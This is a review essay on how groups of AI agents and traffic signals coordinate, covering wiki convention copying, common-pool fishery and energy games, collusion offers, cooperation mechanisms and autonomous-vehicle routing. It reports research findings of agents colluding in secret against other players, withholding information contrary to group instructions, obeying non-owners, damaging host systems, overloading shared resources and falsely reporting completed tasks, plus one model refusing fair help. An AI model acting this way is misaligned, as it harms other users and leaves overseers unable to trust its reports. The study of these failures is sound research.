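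Agents kept no memories between runs, yet within about a day they had developed common ways of writing. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, attribute most of this to *proportional copying*, in which the probability that an agent chooses an option is close to that option's share of what the agent can see. If a fifth of the recent names contain "Scout", about a fifth of the newcomers put "Scout" in their own names. The researchers could test this because the wiki's records preserve what was visible before each edit. They studied 1,201 user names that had been used to write on pages about the test, and built a simple model for each of three choices.

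A newcomer deciding where to write creates a page with probability c = 0.26. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that edit's page. A page with 20 of those edits then has a 20 percent chance of being chosen, and each new message moves it back to the top of the list. The researchers took c directly from the records, and the model closely matches the number of writers on each page.

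| Names that wrote on the page | Share of pages in the model | Share of pages on the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

**What to call itself.** Each new name has three pieces. The model copies each piece from one of the last 30 names with probability 1 − ε and invents it with probability ε. With ε = 0.07, it produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki. The most common piece appears 477 times in the model and 432 times on the wiki. These two matches are weak evidence because the researchers chose ε to fit them. A better test is that the model also reproduces the frequencies of the pieces between the most common and the rarest.

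**How to phrase the message.** Here two forms compete, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round. If ρ is the share of form A already on the page, the next writer uses A with probability

μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ.

The constants μ_A and μ_B, called floors, are the probabilities of writing each form when only the other is visible. If the floor is 0.05 for "R4" and 0.04 for the other form, and eight of ten earlier uses are "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.78. De Marzo and colleagues describe all three models as having one free parameter, but this one has two for each pair of forms. Across 17 pairs, the model reproduces most of each page's tendency to develop its own style. Two uses on the same page agreed more often than two uses on different pages, by 19 percentage points on the wiki and 15 in the model.

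### How early writers steer later ones

Proportional copying preserves an early lead. If both floors are zero and three of the first four uses on a page are "R4", the next writer uses "R4" with probability 3/4, so on average the share stays at 3/4 however long the page grows.

Floors above zero weaken this influence because they pull the share back towards the agents' own habits. The two floors add up to an average of 0.09 for terms invented on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capital letters. Suppose the two floors are equal and the first four uses on a page all have the same form. The equation then implies that after 40 uses, that form's share averages 91 percent for an invented term and 77 percent for a typographic habit. New terms and procedures are therefore easiest to plant, since the agents have no existing habits for them.

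De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever reaches such a site first can steer the population without access to the models or their instructions. They infer this from the copying pattern and did not test it by planting a convention. Deliberate proposals had mixed success on the wiki. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) finds that one agent suggested a short marker for each round just before such markers spread to most newcomers. However, four agents' proposals for naming pages lasted less than five hours. The names that caught on combined the data source, topic, date and round, all of which were already in every agent's task description.

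Lütje's analysis also suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. When a round marker was already on the page, 92 percent of newcomers used one in their first message, compared with 36 percent when there was none. But of the newcomers who used a marker, 37.5 percent had none on their page to copy. Some had already requested other pages that contained one. Others may have produced it because they had the same model and the same task description, much as copies of one model named the same city in the experiments by Ballestero and colleagues. The archive does not show which model the agents ran on, so the wiki is weaker evidence about identical copies than the two-road experiment.

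It is also unclear whether the coordination helped the agents. The first report of an answer typically appeared 3.4 hours before a later group reached the same question, early enough to be used. Yet among 510 groups whose progress left traces on the wiki, Lütje found no robust link between coordinating and getting further in the test. The traces do not record whether answers were correct, so Lütje could have missed a benefit.

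### Why identical signals do not all turn green together

Traffic signals that share parameters are also copies of one policy, but this did no visible harm on the 13-junction road that Song and colleagues simulated. A copy's choice depends on both its private observations and those it shares with the other copies. Each signal on that road observed only its own lanes, so the copies turned green one after another as a platoon of vehicles reached them. In the two-road game, the agents also had different personal histories, but they all received the same warning and gave it far more weight than their own histories.

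Private observations are not always enough to make copies act differently. In the two-road game without a broadcast, each agent knew only its own travel times, but on any given day an agent could only have been on a slow road or a fast one, and all the agents on the slow road reacted alike. The traffic signals' observations varied more, and the differences corresponded to what each junction needed to do.

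Identical signals could therefore run into the same trouble if a city sent all of them one message. For example, a traffic centre might warn every junction of heavy traffic on the main road. If the shared policy responded by lengthening the main-road green, all the junctions would do so at once, even those whose main road was empty, and could push cars together onto the same short road. The signal studies described so far do not test this, but Ezaki and colleagues found a similar effect in simple learning drivers they simulated for comparison. The drivers stayed near balance without a report and swung between the roads when all of them received the same travel times.

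### Testing groups of agents

A test of one agent would probably have missed the problem on the two roads. Avoiding a road because others may crowd onto it is a reasonable choice, and in a balanced group it adds no delay, since both roads take about 60 minutes. Even a trial with 5 agents among 20 drivers would have looked fine, because people and agents both averaged 61 minutes. The delay appeared only as the agents' share grew. De Marzo and colleagues make the same point about the wiki: "None of this is visible one agent at a time".

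Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations, varying the messages agents receive, and reporting what each kind of participant loses. Their results also suggest varying the share of agents and the mix of models. A company that deploys an agent may not know how many other drivers or shoppers use the same model, and a result at one share is weak evidence about what would happen at others.

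Large tests are expensive if every agent calls a language model in every round. The main two-road experiment alone took 118,000 decisions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reduces the cost by having a model write down a strategy once and translate it into a program, which can play any number of rounds. This makes tests with hundreds of agents practical, but a fixed program can respond only to the kinds of information its strategy covers. Such a program might not have reacted to the sentence that caused the jam in the two-road game, so developers would still need some tests with live models.

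Such tests could also check simple remedies. If an ordinary random-number generator chose each driver's road, 50 drivers would average 60.8 minutes regardless of the broadcast. Random choice works on two identical roads because an even split is best. Where the options differ in capacity, the designer would have to know the right proportions or let the agents learn them.

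## Language-model agents and a common stock

In the two-road experiment, the lanes were empty at the start of each day, whatever the drivers had done the day before. Overusing other shared resources can leave less for later. A *common-pool resource* is a limited resource open to several users, where what one takes is lost to the others. Some of these, such as fish and pasture, regrow only from what the users leave behind.

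### Five fishers and a lake

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can each take 10 tons every month indefinitely (the *sustainable harvest*), because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100.

Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons instead. Only 40 tons remain, so the next month starts with 80. To refill the lake, the group must again leave 50 tons, so it can catch only 30 that month instead of 50. If all five share the cut equally, each loses 4 tons. The fisher who took extra has gained 10 tons and lost 4, while the other four have lost 16 between them. A sole owner of the lake who took 10 extra tons would lose 20 the next month, but one fisher in five bears only a fifth of that loss.

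The temptation to overfish depends on how the others respond. If the group never lets the stock recover above 80 tons, everyone's catch falls to 8 tons a month. The greedy fisher then loses 2 tons every month, so the extra catch is worthwhile only if the monthly discount factor is below 0.83. If all five take 20 tons in the same month, the lake is permanently empty.

A traffic signal does not face this problem in light traffic, because the road ahead clears between greens and sending ten cars now leaves just as much room for the next ten. When roads fill, free space becomes a common stock for all the junctions that feed the same road, and a junction that uses too much of it can cause spillback that blocks the others. The comparison with a lake is imperfect, because an empty lake never recovers, while space on a full road returns as fast as the next junction lets cars out, unless the whole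 network locks up.

### GovSim and its successors

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used this lake in a simulation called GovSim, along with equivalent versions about a pasture and a polluted river. Five copies of a language model choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock collapses first. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, keeping the resource going to the end in 53 percent of runs. Most of the others exhausted it within the first two months. Overuse rose by 22 percent when the researchers removed the discussion. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33 percent.

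Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a similar fishery with eight newer models from four companies. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish per round, or 35 in total, and the lake could supply 50. Even so, only 52.5 percent of the groups lasted 12 rounds without an agent starving. The share rose to 75 percent when agents could write binding laws as short programs and vote on them. With 40 runs per condition, this difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons.

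In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Laws then made almost no difference, raising the share of groups that survived without starvation from zero to 2.5 percent. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member but nearly always voted them down. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury raised the share to 27.5 percent, and almost all of these groups kept all five members.

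### An energy store that runs low

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point at which depletion begins. In their simulation, four copies of one model each manage an electricity user with its own battery and a daytime surplus. After using that surplus, each still lacks 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, so the group needs 11 kWh from a shared store that holds 60. Each day the store regrows by

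r S (1 − S/60),

where S is the energy in it and r is the growth rate. Regrowth is highest when the store is half full. With r = 0.611, it is 9.2 kWh at that level but only 5.1 kWh when the store is down to 10. Overuse therefore reduces the next day's regrowth too. If the store starts half full and the group draws 11 kWh every night, it runs empty in the tenth round, leaving wear on the store out of the calculation. To prevent this, the four agents together need to save less than 2 kWh a night, by switching off flexible demand or contributing some of their surplus.

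The prompt told each agent to maintain its own electricity supply for as long as the run lasted. It also warned that heavy use could reduce the store's future capacity. The agents could not communicate, and they did not know that a run had 24 rounds. The table shows how far below half full the store was, averaged over a run. The last two rows are calculations for comparison.

| Highest possible regrowth per day | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.2 kWh |
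|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |
| Open access, γ = 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |
| Open access or social planner, γ = 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The *social-planner* calculation finds the single policy that gives the group the best service over time when all four agents follow it. In the *open-access* calculation, each agent maximises only its own service, given what the others do. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the agents preserve the store in both calculations. With 0.90, the open-access agents drain it once regrowth falls below the group's needs. Service ten rounds ahead counts for 60 percent of its full value at 0.95 and 35 percent at 0.90.

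Selfishness alone does not explain the depletion, since patient selfish agents would have kept the store half full. Selfishness is probably less destructive here than at the lake because agents have no use for surplus energy. The models' results resembled those of impatient agents, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not conclude that the models discount the future. Poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could produce the same results.

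At the lowest growth rate, the agents emptied the store in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 46 to 10 percent but did not help the other two models. The good results in the first two columns are weak evidence of restraint, because the agents in those conditions could meet all their needs without holding back.

### When helping costs nothing

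A fisher who holds back gives up part of the catch, but in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), agents could cooperate without giving anything up. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds, and each task required four of 100 pieces of information scattered among the agents. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

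A simple program that requests every missing piece and answers every request completes about 204 tasks. The table shows the results of four of the eight models as a fraction of that number. In the second column of figures, the system made all the requests, so agents mainly had to decide whether to share. In the third, the system answered all the requests.

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automatic | Answers automatic |
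|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The o3 agents could do the work but often withheld information. One agent described a piece of information in its private notes as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth as much as completing a task, nearly tripled the number of tasks they completed.

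The figures for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its agents answered 95 percent of requests when they did everything themselves, but their output fell by two-thirds when the system made the requests. Automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved, in which case the second column measures more than their willingness to share.

Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between the models' general capability and their results. Eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction, and all eight date from 2025. The comparison does show that a more capable model can do much worse than a weaker one from the same company, even when there is no incentive to be selfish.

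### Strategies written as code

Restraint also becomes harder to sustain in large groups. The May 2026 version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* includes a game in which each player takes either a restrained share of a regrowing stock or twice that share. If everyone holds back, the stock recovers fully. By the game's growth rule, one greedy player in a group of 4 cuts the next round's stock to 84 percent of capacity, while one in a group of 64 cuts it only to 99 percent. The greedy player doubles its harvest in either group, so it has much less reason to stop in the large one.

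The researchers instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as programs, some to benefit the group and some for individual gain. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. When the programs played in groups of four, 56 percent of users ended up with the instruction to benefit the group, and total rewards were 91 percent of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, the figures were 19 and 15 percent.

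The first version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, from February 2026, reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The May version compares only three current models and omits this claim, so the claim deserves less weight than the result on group size. If the trend is real, newer models may just be better at carrying out a selfish instruction, without being more selfish themselves.

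### Secret alliances

Some agents may also cooperate against the rest of the group. In the game Cleanup, four agents pick apples that grow only while someone keeps a shared river clean. Cleaning takes time away from picking, and agents can briefly freeze one another. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) used this game and a card game based on bluffing. They offered agents a private channel or secret strategic hints to share with one partner, and told them that using these would be unfair to the other players.

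Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of these offers. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused all of them, but often accepted when the same offer was worded neutrally. Claude also refused tools that were open to all players, so its refusals did not show that it could tell fair from unfair help.

Many alliances never formed because they needed the partner's consent. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but nearly always invited Claude, which declined, so only 3 percent of these offers led to an alliance. In full games with four small open-weight models, alliance members coordinated against the other players, who fell behind, and rewards became less equal, which fits the definition of collusion. Stronger models were tested only on whether they would accept an alliance, so the games provide less evidence about how they would use one.

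### Contracts, mediators, repeated play and reputation

System designers can also change the situation so that agents gain by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to do this, using six models that played one another. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players earn 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, and the recent models nearly always defected.

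- *Contracts* add payments between players. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2 points, it ends up with 1 and the partner with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.
- A *mediator* plays for those who delegate their choice to it. It can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A player whose partner has delegated earns 2 points by delegating too, and at most 1 by refusing.
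- *Repeated play* keeps the same partners together. In the main tests, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. Against a partner that stops cooperating for good after one defection, a player that always cooperates earns 10 points on average, and one that always defects earns 7.
- *Reputation* gives each player a new partner every round, along with that partner's record.

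All four can in theory sustain full cooperation among selfish players, but their results differed widely. The table gives average payoffs over four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
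|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Models made poor use of reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and more detailed records made matters worse. Contracts and mediators left them less to work out. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that this may explain the ranking, but cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each arrangement. A reputation system with an agreed rule for judging records might do better.

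None of the four games has a stock that regrows, so applying the ranking to a fishery or an energy store is an inference. At the lake, a contract could require anyone who catches more than 10 tons to give the excess to the others. This would remove the gain from overfishing, but someone would have to measure the catches and enforce the transfer, which the simulations did automatically. Tewolde also warns that such arrangements could help agents collude. Sellers could use a similar contract to penalise price cuts.

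### How much depends on the prompt and the game

Small changes in wording had large effects in several of these experiments. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memories saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and groups survived four months longer on average. The sentence encouraged agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, but it also gave them the size of the sustainable harvest, which many models had failed to work out.

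Rehm asked agents to vote on a fixed law that would permanently remove one member. Agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 percent depending on a single added sentence. A law for immediate removal passed in 8 percent of votes when the preview named the victim, while a version that postponed the removal passed in 55 percent. Such votes are therefore weak evidence of a stable willingness to make sacrifices.

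Instructions also limit what some of the other results can show. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected in a single round was following instructions. But the o3 agents in the information-sharing game withheld help despite instructions to benefit the group. In the energy simulation, the prompt stayed the same while the growth rate changed, so the wording cannot explain why depletion began when regrowth fell below demand. A different prompt might still have prevented the depletion.

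Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary computer work, in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second, which overloaded the system. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Bandwidth does not have to regrow, so the system could presumably have recovered once the requests stopped. The experiment shows that agents can overload a shared resource outside a textbook game, but it does not show how often they would exhaust one that needs time to recover.

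### Groups that mix developers' models

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, but Tewolde and colleagues mixed models from different companies. Under contracts, the average payoff was high but unevenly divided. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if every model had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Better cooperation in a mixed group can therefore still leave one company's users with much less than another's.

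The 512 simulated users also chose among models from three companies, but this diversity did not prevent poor outcomes in groups of 64, where selfish strategies from all three models remained in use.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed and single-model groups more directly. It placed ten agents in each simulated town for 15 days. The agents could vote on rules, and they died if they ran out of energy. All ten survived in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town and the Gemini 3 Flash town, while none survived in the Grok 4.1 Fast town or the GPT-5-mini town. Three survived in a town that mixed all four models. The published figures come from one representative run per town, though the paper reports that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes.

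They also report that the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than among its own copies, so it is risky to predict a mixed group's behaviour by averaging the results of single-model groups. Survival in the town is an imperfect measure of restraint, since all ten Gemini agents survived while thefts, assaults and arson kept increasing.

Researchers could run a cleaner test with the energy store, using two GPT and two Grok agents and then four of each, with the same growth rate and prompt. Recording each agent's withdrawals would show whether the more cautious agents slowed the depletion or merely left more energy for the others.

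## Where agent deployments differ from road networks

The signals in most of the traffic experiments belong to one owner, keep the same neighbours and can do little except change their lights. This is often not true of AI agents from different companies. Five differences matter because each weakens something that helps signals coordinate.

### Sharing out the road and using it up

A traffic signal divides green time among drivers without taking up road space, and drivers benefit when it clears a queue quickly. A car occupies space that other cars could have used, so whatever shortens its trip may lengthen theirs. When agents use up a resource that others need, an agent's own reward is a poorer guide to the result for the whole group. AI agents that book appointments or send jobs to a busy server do this too, so they resemble cars more than signals, and the closest traffic experiments are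 those in which vehicles learn their routes.

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 commuters with two routes to work. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way where the two meet. Trips average 53 seconds if everyone takes the shorter route and 66 seconds if everyone takes the longer one. In both cases, no driver gains by switching alone. Once the human drivers had settled on the shorter route, ten of them changed to autonomous vehicles that had to learn from scratch which route to take.

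A single autonomous vehicle soon learned to take the route most other vehicles took. With ten autonomous vehicles, only two of seven learning methods found the shorter route, and they needed thousands of simulated days. Under the other five methods, trips averaged 67 to 72 seconds, slower than if everyone had taken the longer route. One of the three independent methods succeeded, as did one of the four centrally trained methods, so central training made no obvious difference.

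The give-way rule probably explains much of the trouble. While the vehicles experiment, some take the longer route and hold up those on the shorter one, making the shorter route look like the worse choice. In one case from a follow-up study, removing a single car from the longer route would have saved a car on the shorter one 21 seconds. That study, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), added each vehicle's effect on other trips to its reward. All three learning methods tested then found the shorter route, most of them within a few hundred days. This required no sacrifice from any vehicle, because on this network the best route for each vehicle is also the best for the group.

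In a model of the real town of Saint-Arnoult, where the two can differ, the same change saved 111 drivers 5 seconds out of a combined 27,494, which is well within the variation between runs.

A larger test gives a clearer picture. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 drivers in the German city of Ingolstadt. After 300 days, 40 percent of them switched to autonomous vehicles, each an independent learner with four routes to choose from. The reward of vehicle i was

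rᵢ = −eᵢ − β mᵢ,

where eᵢ is its own travel time, mᵢ is the total time that its presence adds to everyone else's trips, and β sets how much that counts. The table compares travel times after training with those before the switch.

| Weight β on other people's delay | Human drivers | Autonomous vehicles | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
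| 0.2 | 1.0% longer | 2.5% shorter | 0.4% shorter |

Selfish learning slightly improved traffic as a whole but made trips longer for people who still drove themselves. Adding a small weight on others' delay to each vehicle's reward helped both groups. Doubling that weight undid the overall gain, even though it brought the reward closer to the city's goal. The broader reward may be too noisy to learn from, as network-wide rewards probably were for signals.

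The burden of being considerate can also fall on a few. In one version, only the tenth of autonomous vehicles whose choices most affected traffic had the broader reward. Their trips became 0.2 percent longer than before the switch, while the selfish vehicles' trips became 4.2 percent shorter. The vehicles with the broader reward might have done badly with a selfish one too, and the published figures are not enough to tell. Still, a company that adopted the broader reward alone would have reason to worry about its customers.

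The human drivers in Ingolstadt kept their old habits, so they could not avoid roads that the autonomous vehicles had filled. In the two-road game with language-model agents, people learned to avoid the road that the agents had filled.

### Signals on either side of a boundary

One authority usually owns all the signals in a city and sets their rewards, which helps the signals cooperate. Agents with different owners have no such shared authority. Hammond and colleagues distinguish *miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together, from *conflict*, in which their goals differ. A city can end a conflict between two of its signals by changing a reward, but nobody can do the same for agents owned by two different companies.

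Roads offer a partial test, because platoons of cars cross city limits. Junctions on either side of a boundary are physically linked like any others, but they may have different equipment, timetables and priorities. Timbrook, Trombly and Gupta (2002), in *Cross-Jurisdictional Signal Coordination Case Studies*, describe what it took to run a green wave across such boundaries in five American regions.

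Neighboring agencies need clocks that agree and the same cycle length, or a simple multiple of it, to coordinate their signals. If the clocks drift 10 seconds apart, a red light stops half the cars in a 20-second platoon that exactly fit its green before. On a road shared by Maryland and Washington, Maryland's controllers counted their cycles from 3:15 a.m., and engineers did not yet know whether the other two agencies' systems could do the same. Agencies around Tucson could not always agree on a common cycle because they had different views on left turns and pedestrian crossings.

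Agreements also lapsed. A cable had once linked the signals of Montgomery County and Washington along Wisconsin Avenue, but the arrangement fell out of use and apparently left no records. The two sides began talking again only after a land developer proposed new timings.

Coordination worked well near Denver, where the state, a county and a city together owned 49 signals on four main roads. A regional council collected the data, drew up a joint plan, revised it after the owners commented and checked the result on the road. Travel times fell by 13 percent, though some of that may have come from better timing within each agency's own area. Timbrook and colleagues conclude that cooperation between agencies mattered more than equipment, and that some agencies had to accept a cycle length that suited them less well.

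Newer programmes rely on similar institutions. Mid-America Regional Council's *Operation Green Light* brings together 27 cities in Kansas and Missouri and both states' transport departments, with written agreements on who pays and who operates what (*Operation Green Light ATMS*). When the programme tested shared data systems from four vendors, one partner's data never arrived because of delays in its IT department. The vendors' contracts also limited what the programme could publish about poor results. Mid-America Regional Council (2025) reports that the main obstacles to wider use were institutional, educational and budgetary.

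In Orange County, California, cities keep control of their own signals under the *2023 Local Signal Synchronization Plan* (2022), but the county's transport authority, OCTA, has worked with them to synchronise 3,789 intersections since 2008. OCTA's *Signal Synchronization Makes Driving Easier Every Day in Orange County* reports that this has cut travel times by 13 percent and stops by 28 percent. The work continues one road at a time. Voice of OC's *Driving Through North Orange County Could Get Easier* (2026) describes a new project in which Anaheim will lead three neighbouring cities in coordinating 58 intersections.

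Traffic signals that learn to respond to approaching platoons of cars might not need a common clock, but holding cars back to help a neighboring city would still require an agreement between the two cities.

### When the owners compete

Neighbouring cities rarely gain from each other's traffic jams. Companies sometimes can. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulate fleets of autonomous vehicles whose income depends on how many drivers join them. Every day 200 drivers travel on two identical roads, and a road that carries q of them takes

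5 × (1 + (q/100)²) minutes.

With 100 drivers on each road, every trip takes 10 minutes. Suppose half the drivers belong to one fleet. Each day, the fleet picks a road at random and sends 10 of its drivers there and 90 to the other road. If the independent drivers split evenly, the roads carry 60 and 140 cars, and the trips take 6.8 and 14.8 minutes. The average over all drivers rises from 10 minutes to 12.4.

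This can still be good for the fleet. Independent drivers cannot know which road will be fast, so they now average 10.8 minutes. Someone who finds a minute in an autonomous vehicle 10 percent more unpleasant than a minute at the wheel prefers to drive when the roads are balanced. If the fleet promises this person the fast road every day, the trip feels like 7.5 minutes and joining becomes attractive. Members who like being driven will accept the slow road. To someone who finds that time 30 percent less unpleasant than driving, 14.8 minutes feel like 10.4, which is still better than the 10.8 minutes an independent driver averages.

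In the simulations, a single fleet that randomised its routes in this way won more customers than one that aimed for the shortest average trip. When two fleets competed and one randomised, the other could not keep up by routing its cars sensibly. Travel times became longer and less predictable for everyone. The researchers wrote these strategies by hand and assumed that each fleet knew its customers' preferences, so the result shows that competition rewards randomised routing, but not whether learning agents would discover it.

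As a remedy, they propose paying fleets partly for market share and partly for low average travel time across the system. When the two parts of the payment had about equal weight, sensible routing became competitive again. A city that pays the fleets this way can restore some of the common reward that it would set directly for its own signals.

### A short list of actions

A signal can keep its phase or change it, within strict limits. Its controller enforces a minimum green time. In the United States, a separate device in the roadside cabinet, the *conflict monitor*, checks the lights themselves and switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting movements ever have green together. A learned policy cannot override it. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) argue in *The Real Deal* that authorities will not trust learning controllers without assurances of this kind.

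These limits also help signals learn about one another, because junctions affect each other only through traffic, which detectors can measure. A language-model agent may be able to send email, write files, run programs or start other agents. Such agents can also influence one another outside their shared environment, and they can change the environment itself. The agents that used a German wiki as a message board did both.

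In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents lasting memory, email accounts, Discord chat access, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents in a live laboratory system, some in good faith and some looking for weaknesses. The paper's eleven cases include agents obeying people who were not their owners, damaging the systems they ran on and using computing resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. Because the researchers were searching for failures, the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

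A wider choice of actions can also help agents coordinate. Agents that can exchange messages can agree on a convention in one sentence, whereas two signals might need many platoons to settle on matching timings. Agents can also use contracts and mediators, which raised cooperation in the games described earlier. But competing sellers also used email to form cartels. So coordination among agents depends more on agreement and less on the shared environment than coordination among signals does.

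Companies have limited what their agents do and how they interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, reports on conversations with firms that use agents. Customer-facing agents mostly have narrow tasks, such as extracting information from documents or answering queries from a handbook. Where several agents take part, one usually hands the whole case to the next, so only one is active at a time. This removes many opportunities for agents to interfere with one another but also leaves them less able to solve unfamiliar problems.

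A conflict monitor is harder to build for a general agent than for a traffic signal. A junction with eight movements has only 28 pairs to check for conflicts, but there is no comparable list for an agent that can write and run its own programs. Permissions and human approval can block particular actions, such as payments above a certain amount, but someone has to anticipate each action.

### Neighbours that change

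Agents that learn side by side do best when their neighbours stay long enough for them to adapt. Junctions do not move, and their settings change slowly. Axios' *Phone data to retime traffic signals in KC using federal grant* (2025) reports that Operation Green Light retimed 73 lights in 2024, about a tenth of the more than 750 it manages. An AI agent, by contrast, may exist for a single task, and its developer may replace the model behind it several times a year. If ten agents share a system and each is updated every 90 days, one of them changes about every nine days on average.

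Some learning methods would never catch up. The autonomous vehicles in the 22-driver experiment trained for 8,000 simulated days, or almost 22 years of commuting. Psarou and colleagues also let the human drivers change routes in response to the vehicles. The two methods that had found the shorter route still converged, but the system shifted towards the longer one. Average trip times rose from 57 to 70 seconds with one method and from 54 to 72 with the other. A policy can therefore converge and still lead to a worse average outcome if other agents are adapting too.

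Turnover also makes it harder to deter agents from misbehaving. Reid and colleagues note that an agent's identity may be temporary and that threats such as dismissal don't deter it. Repeated play sustains cooperation only if the same partners are likely to meet again, and a reputation system fails if an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Turnover weakens harmful coordination too, as it did among Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs when one seller came and went at random.

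A group of similar agents loses less when one leaves, because a replacement running the same model will probably behave much as its predecessor did, faults included. Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw can appear in every copy at once, which has no equivalent in a human workforce.

Road networks are not completely stable either. Ding and Pournaras point out that the communication links between controllers can change even though the junctions are fixed. Such changes would affect signals that depend on messages from their neighbours, but would have little effect on signals that respond only to approaching cars.

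### Links that nobody has mapped

Engineers can see from a map which junctions affect one another. A square grid of 1,000 junctions has fewer than 2,000 roads between them. But 1,000 AI agents form 499,500 possible pairs, and any pair might interact through a message, a price or a file. Reid and colleagues found that assistants for different employees of the same firm may work in the same documents, calendars or program code, although few organisations have connected their agents on purpose.

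This weakens the designer's control over rewards, because a developer cannot include the effect on another agent without knowing that the agent exists.

In the Ingolstadt experiment, the traffic researchers could measure how much one vehicle delayed the others by simulating the same day again without it. No one can replay a day in a real market with one agent missing. Even in simulation, the method took about 4.1 million extra runs for 414 vehicles over 10,000 days. Calculating the delay only for the 40 percent of vehicles that mattered most reduced this to about 2.5 million, including the runs used to identify those vehicles, and kept roughly two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

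The advantage of roads is smaller in practice than in a simulator. About two-thirds of the signals in Operation Green Light lack the detectors needed for detailed performance data. The Mid-America Regional Council estimates that installing them would cost at least $25,000 per junction, or $12.5 million in all. Simulators are also better at reproducing how cars follow one another than how people decide whether, when and by what route to travel. But engineers know which data they lack and roughly what collecting them would cost.

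Even the records available for deployed agents can be misleading. A traffic signal's queue count comes from a separate detector, but an agent reports on its own work. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

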